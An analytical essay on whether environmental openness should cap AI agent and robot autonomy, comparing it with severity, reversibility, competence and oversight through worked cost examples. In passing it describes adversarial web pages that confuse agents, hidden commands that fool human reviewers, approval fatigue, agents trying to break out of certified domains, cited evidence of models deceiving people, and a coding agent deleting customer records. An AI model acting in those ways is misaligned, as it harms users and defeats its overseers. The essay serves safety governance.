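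Outsiders can also change the scene. An attacker can write a web page to confuse an agent and revise it each time the agent resists, whereas nobody drops a glove in a warehouse in order to confuse a robot. Missing-mass estimates fail online for this reason. An agent's first month on a website may be uneventful only because nobody has yet found the agent worth attacking, and the risk can jump when it gains access to a payment system. An operator should therefore repeat the attack tests whenever the agent gets something new that is worth stealing, even if it still visits the same sites.

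## Openness compared with other grounds for autonomy

The argument for letting openness limit autonomy has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents meet more novel entities in open scenes than in closed ones.
2. They mishandle novel entities more often than familiar ones, and may not notice that an entity is novel.
3. A person who had to approve their actions would prevent many of these mistakes.
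4. Somebody can judge how open a scene is before an agent starts work there.
5. Therefore, the more open the scene, the less an agent should do without approval.

All four premises are at least partly true, but the step to the conclusion is weak because none of the premises concerns how much harm a mistake would do.

### Testing the premises

A cap on autonomy should depend on the missing mass, which measures how often surprises come, rather than on whether the scene is open. An open scene will usually bring more surprises than a closed one to the same agent, prepared with the same care. But a driverless shuttle on a quiet street may go a month without meeting anything unlisted, while a robot in a carelessly specified factory cell may meet something unlisted every day.

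Most recalls of Waymo's driverless cars involved familiar things, which counts against the second premise, that agents mishandle novel entities more often than familiar ones. But a car can respond safely to nearly every unfamiliar object by keeping clear of it, and no single response is safe for every hand signal or every sentence on a web page. The premise is therefore most plausible where an agent has to understand what an entity means. An operator can check it during supervised work by comparing how often the agent mishandles novel and familiar entities. If the rates were 1.2% and 1%, the premise would be true, but the difference would probably be too small to justify a rule.

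The third premise assumes that a person would catch what the agent gets wrong, which depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, adapts a calculation from research on software reliability. Let b be the chance that the agent makes a mistake in a given situation, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all situations, the chance that a mistake gets past both is

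E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the agent and the checker tend to have high error rates in the same situations. Suppose that 10% of situations are hard for both. In these, the agent makes a mistake half the time and the checker misses half of the agent's mistakes. In the rest, both rates are 1%. Both rates then average 5.9% across all situations. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate that the agent will make a mistake the checker misses in 0.35% of situations, but the true figure is 2.5%, about seven times as high.

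Human approval should therefore help most with things that are novel to the agent but ordinary to people. For example, nearly any adult would know not to pull on an oxygen hose. But it may help less with a command hidden in a long code file, which may fool the person as easily as the agent.

People also get worse at checking with practice. Ghanem cites research in which experts stopped paying attention to automation that was consistently right, and started again when its reliability varied. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that two AI companies, Perplexity and Anthropic, have identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Detectors that raise mostly false alarms will make this fatigue worse. Ghanem proposes having reviewers record their judgement before they see the machine's, and planting known faults to count how many they catch.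 A reviewer who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't checking its work. An operator who relies on human approval should have to report what share of planted faults its reviewers catch, just as a maker reports how often its robot fails.

Openness is easy to judge beforehand in extreme cases, such as a fenced cell or a city street. It is harder to judge in a warehouse, and any judgement can go out of date. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes certifying operational design domains for language-model agents, so that leaving the certified domain would void every guarantee that depends on that domain. The paper lists drift as an open problem because a check that the agent is still inside its domain may become unreliable once conditions change. Repeating the frozen-list test would reveal some kinds of drift, but not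 an agent's own attempts to break out.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that the mistakes be bad enough to justify the supervision. A laundry robot that puts an unfamiliar kind of sock in the wrong drawer doesn't need a person to approve its every move. A defender of the gate can reply that estimating harm also requires a list of what the robot might meet, because nobody can estimate the damage from mishandling something nobody has thought of. This is the best argument for paying attention to openness, but it is much weaker when a maker can limit the damage whatever the robot meets, for example by capping the robot's force to reduce injuries from contact.

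### Chen's closedness criterion

Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China, has come closest to stating an openness criterion outright. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Chen argues that existing AI is suitable only for closed application scenarios. Chen gives fuller reasons in *大模型的逻辑增强与人工智能驱动的行业创新* (2024), a paper on language models in manufacturing.

Chen divides AI methods into two families. "Brute-force" methods, such as formal reasoning and planning, apply explicit rules and can be logically reliable, but they can't properly handle vague or incomplete descriptions. "Training" methods, which include large language models, accept any description but depend on data, and Chen holds that an open scene can never supply enough. Chen also considers natural language open, so on this view more text can't make a language model reliable at logic.

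An engineer can sometimes close a scene by describing it differently. Chen's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A classical planner values a move a in position s as

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

Here R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on future rewards, V(s′) is the value of the next position, and T is the probability of reaching that position. T depends on the opponent, whom the program can't fully know. AlphaGo Zero instead used

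Q(s, a) = Σ V(s′) / N(s, a)

This is the average estimated chance of winning over the N times the program tried the move in its search. The program learned to make these estimates by playing against itself, so it didn't need information about how a particular opponent would reply.

Like chess, Go was already a closed scene with a hostile opponent. Chen's idea of closedness is therefore more demanding and requires a description that leaves no task-relevant uncertainty.

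For factories, Chen proposes choosing a limited part of an industry, changing its equipment and processes where necessary, and describing it in a precise language. Engineers then build and verify a knowledge base and a reasoning program in that language. A language model only translates the user's request, and even in this closed scene, an engineer confirms each translation before the reasoning program runs. The openness criterion concerns where AI can be reliable, so using it to decide when to grant autonomy would require a further rule.

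General-purpose models have weakened the criterion considerably. Chen's evidence includes a 2023 test in which a model counted 27 negation signs as 28. In another test, ChatGPT answered that 36 yuan would buy five toys at 6 yuan each, then explained why the answer was six. Current models do far harder mathematics. The claim about training data is also outdated. Robots have tidied homes that were absent from their training data, and GPT-6 Astra can control robots without special training in it. A model trained on much of the internet already has a good deal of information relevant to most new scenes.

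Two parts of Chen's case have held up better. Chen counts a program as logically reliable at a task only if it is always right, and reports that specialised industries often require at least 99.9% accuracy. Such a standard is very hard to guarantee in an open scene, although applying it to driving would rule out human drivers too. Chen also requires that if a system doesn't know p, it knows that it doesn't (¬Kp ⊃ K¬Kp). A robot with this ability could stop whenever it met something it didn't understand, but the experiments on novelty detection show that current systems don't reliably have it.

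### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues start from the opposite position, treating autonomy as the developer's choice. In their main example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, tools and computer stay the same, and only the user's role varies.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
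| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plans the research and makes the decisions |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edits the plan, does the rest, and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking for direction | Gives feedback and preferences, but may be unable to take over |
| Approver | Does almost everything | Supplies passwords and approves consequential steps |
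| Observer | Does everything and works around obstacles | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

The example shows that an agent's environment doesn't determine its autonomy, but not whether the environment should limit it. Feng and colleagues still give the environment a role in two ways. They think an agent whose user only observes may be justified in a closed environment, such as a sandbox, that keeps its actions from affecting the outside world. They also propose *autonomy certificates*, in which an outside body would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, based on its technical specifications and its environment. If either changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

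Such a certificate could easily include a cap based on openness, so Feng and colleagues disagree with the gate's defenders less than they appear to. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents in chemistry, starts further from the defenders' view. It argues that a claim about autonomy has meaning only relative to a domain, which includes the supported tasks, instruments and safety constraints. This is sensible for comparing agents, since an agent that runs its own experiments in one laboratory may be unable to do so in another.

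### Other grounds

Severity and reversibility are the most obvious alternatives to openness. Ghanem's framework for security software uses both, along with the time available for a decision, the existence of an independent check, and an adversary's ability to shape the inputs. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of the five criteria because it "converts an error into a cost." An agent may act with full autonomy only if the potential harm is low, the action can be undone quickly and automatically, there is a good independent check, and adversaries have little influence over the inputs. A person must approve any action that could do serious harm or would be hard to undo, if there is time. For example, an agent looking for flaws may feed a program many random inputs on its own in an isolated environment, but it needs approval to attack a live system.

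*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it, because approval doesn't make an action any easier to undo. For example, a manager's approval doesn't make it possible to recover a deleted database that has no backup. Some scoring schemes mix the properties of an action with how it is supervised. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates potential harm from 1 to 10 and autonomy separately from 1 to 5, but its example of a 10 for harm is direct write access to a trading system or a credit-decision engine without human confirmation, so the lack of supervision counts towards both scores. Someone deciding whether to require confirmation needs to know how harmful the action would be with or without it.

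Agents could also earn autonomy by demonstrating competence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Feng and colleagues suggest a way to measure this, in which testers first run the agent without help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, they add approvals, then feedback, and so on until it passes. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level.

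Competence seems a fairer ground than openness because it rewards a maker whose robot works. But a record of success is good evidence only for scenes like those in which the agent earned it, and a software update can make it obsolete. In an open scene, even a long record may not include the kind of entity that will cause the next accident. The success rate in Feng and colleagues' test would also need to count damage.

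A more cautious view makes human oversight a condition of autonomy in every scene. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) distinguish systems that achieve set objectives, systems that also adapt to changes in their environment, and systems that develop their own objectives. They oppose letting the third kind operate without responsible human oversight, and cite evidence of models deceiving people and pursuing goals that nobody gave them. Keeping such a system in a closed scene doesn't remove this risk, because it can adopt a bad objective anywhere. But few agents in use today choose their own objectives, so this position doesn't determine how much autonomy a warehouse robot, for example, should have.

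For ordinary agents, a more useful criterion is whether people can oversee them. A reviewer needs enough time, information and skill to judge the action. When there is no time for review, Ghanem suggests that an accountable person approve an *action envelope* in advance, meaning a class of reversible actions with fixed limits. The agent can act at full speed inside the envelope, and people inspect a sample of its actions afterwards.

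Whether an agent can stop safely also matters, especially in open scenes, because an agent that can do so doesn't need a plan for every surprise. But something has to trigger the stop in time. Ghanem recommends a halt that works from outside the agent's software, because an attacker who compromises that software may also disable its internal checks. Stopping is itself dangerous for some agents, such as a walking humanoid or a car in front of a fire engine.

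Most practical frameworks, including Singapore's, combine several of these grounds. Ghanem includes exposure to adversaries, the part of openness that matters most online, but has no separate criterion for unexpected events that no adversary caused. Omitting this is reasonable for security software but would be a serious gap for a household robot.

### Three hard cases

The grounds lead to conflicting conclusions about whether to grant autonomy to a robot vacuum in a stranger's home, an automated trader in a closed market, and an offline coding agent that holds the passwords to a company's live systems.

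| Ground | Robot vacuum | Automated trader | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness of the place | Supervise | Allow | Allow |
| Severity and reversibility | Allow | Limit possible losses | Require approval for changes to live data |
| Demonstrated competence | Allow after trials in varied homes | Allow in conditions like those tested | Allow for changes it has made reliably |
| Capacity for oversight | Nobody needs to watch | People are too slow to approve each trade | People can review each change |
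| Safe stop | Stopping is harmless | Stopping leaves investments exposed | Stopping halfway may leave data inconsistent |

Supervising a robot vacuum would be absurd. An openness gate can avoid requiring this by judging openness relative to the job, since a home is nearly closed for a vacuum. The vacuum can still meet an unlisted entity that matters, such as a thin oxygen tube lying across the floor. Keeping the vacuum out of that room would be easier and more effective than having someone approve its movements.

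The trading agent works on an exchange that lists 50 contracts and accepts six types of order. A programmer could list every kind of message it will receive, so a criterion based on openness would allow it to work alone. Suppose a fault makes it lose $2,000 a second. If a person takes 30 seconds to notice and stop it, it will have lost $60,000. A separate program that cuts it off after a loss of $10,000 will act in five seconds, although the contracts it still holds may keep losing value. Even a long record of profits would be weak evidence for letting it work alone if the record came from calm markets, since the prices of the same contracts can move together in new ways.

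Ghanem's framework is unclear about the trader. Its assignment rule allows fast actions to run without individual approval if they are reversible or have a good independent check, and a program that checks orders against fixed limits might qualify as such a check. But the framework also defines this autonomy as covering only reversible actions, and the trader can't undo a completed trade with another firm. At best, it can make the opposite trade, perhaps at a loss. A limit on total losses seems the right solution, because it keeps the harm bearable even when individual trades can't be reversed.

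Suppose a coding agent has no internet access but can reach its company's customer database over an internal network. It handles only source files, test results and database tables. Its employer asks it to "clean up old records", and it deletes every customer who hasn't ordered this year. Neither an openness gate nor Meta's Rule of Two would have required supervision, because nothing was novel and no attacker was involved. If the latest backup is ten hours old, restoring it would also lose ten hours of orders.

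Requiring approval for each change to live data would help, but taking away the agent's passwords would be better. The agent could work on a copy of the database, and a person could test the finished change before applying it. This follows the principle of *least privilege*, that an agent should have only the access it needs, which is the first of the ten principles in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*. Taking away the passwords would greatly reduce the possible harm without making the scene less open.

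### A combined estimate

Openness and severity can go into the same calculation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, describes risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. That gives the risk of a single task or encounter, so an operator also has to multiply by the number of encounters:

expected harm from novelty = novel encounters × chance of mishandling × harm per mistake

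Suppose a robot in an open scene has 100 novel encounters in a month, mishandles 20% of them and does $5 of damage each time. Its expected harm is 100 × 0.2 × $5, or $100. An agent in a nominally closed scene has one novel encounter that month, perhaps because an engineer left something off the list. It has a 50% chance of mishandling the encounter, which would do $1 million of damage, so its expected harm is $500,000. The open scene has 100 times as many novel encounters but one five-thousandth of the expected harm.

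This estimate leaves out failures on familiar entities. If the robot in the open scene also has 10,000 familiar encounters and mishandles 1% of them at $5 each, those failures cost another $500. That is five times the cost of failures on novel entities, so a rule based only on novelty would miss most of the damage.

The estimate also omits the cost of supervision. If a person's check costs $2, approving all 10,100 of the robot's actions in the open scene would cost $20,200 and save at most $600. In the closed scene, 10,000 checks would cost $20,000, and a supervisor with only a one-in-ten chance of catching the expensive mistake would save $50,000 on average. An openness gate would therefore require supervision in the open scene, where it costs more than it saves, and not in the closed scene, where it is worthwhile.

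Withholding autonomy has other disadvantages that are easier to overlook. If a home robot needs somebody to approve each action, a disabled person may be unable to use it at three in the morning. If robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, keeping them off city streets will lead to more injuries. To judge an agent fairly, we have to compare it with whoever would otherwise do the work and count that person's mistakes too.

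The calculation also treats one loss of $500,000 as equal to 100,000 losses of $5, although the single loss might bankrupt a small company. It assumes that no attacker chooses the encounters. For a fleet, the average may be right but not reflect the danger of hundreds of machines making the same mistake on the same day.

The least certain figure is usually the harm per mistake, and openness affects it too. Suppose that one of the robot's 100 novel encounters is with an oxygen hose, and that mishandling it would cost $1 million. The other 99 encounters still add $99 to the expected harm, but the hose adds $200,000. Past experience may give little warning of such accidents. If the robot has had 100 novel encounters without a serious accident, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that fewer than 3% of such encounters lead to one. At $1 million per accident, the expected harm could still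 be as high as $30,000 per encounter.

In a closed scene, an engineer can estimate the harm from mishandling each item on the list. In an open scene, the operator needs some other reason to believe the harm will stay small, such as a weak motor, a loss limit or a database that is only a copy. Without one, the operator should plan for the worst harm the agent could plausibly do, even if every mistake so far has cost $5.
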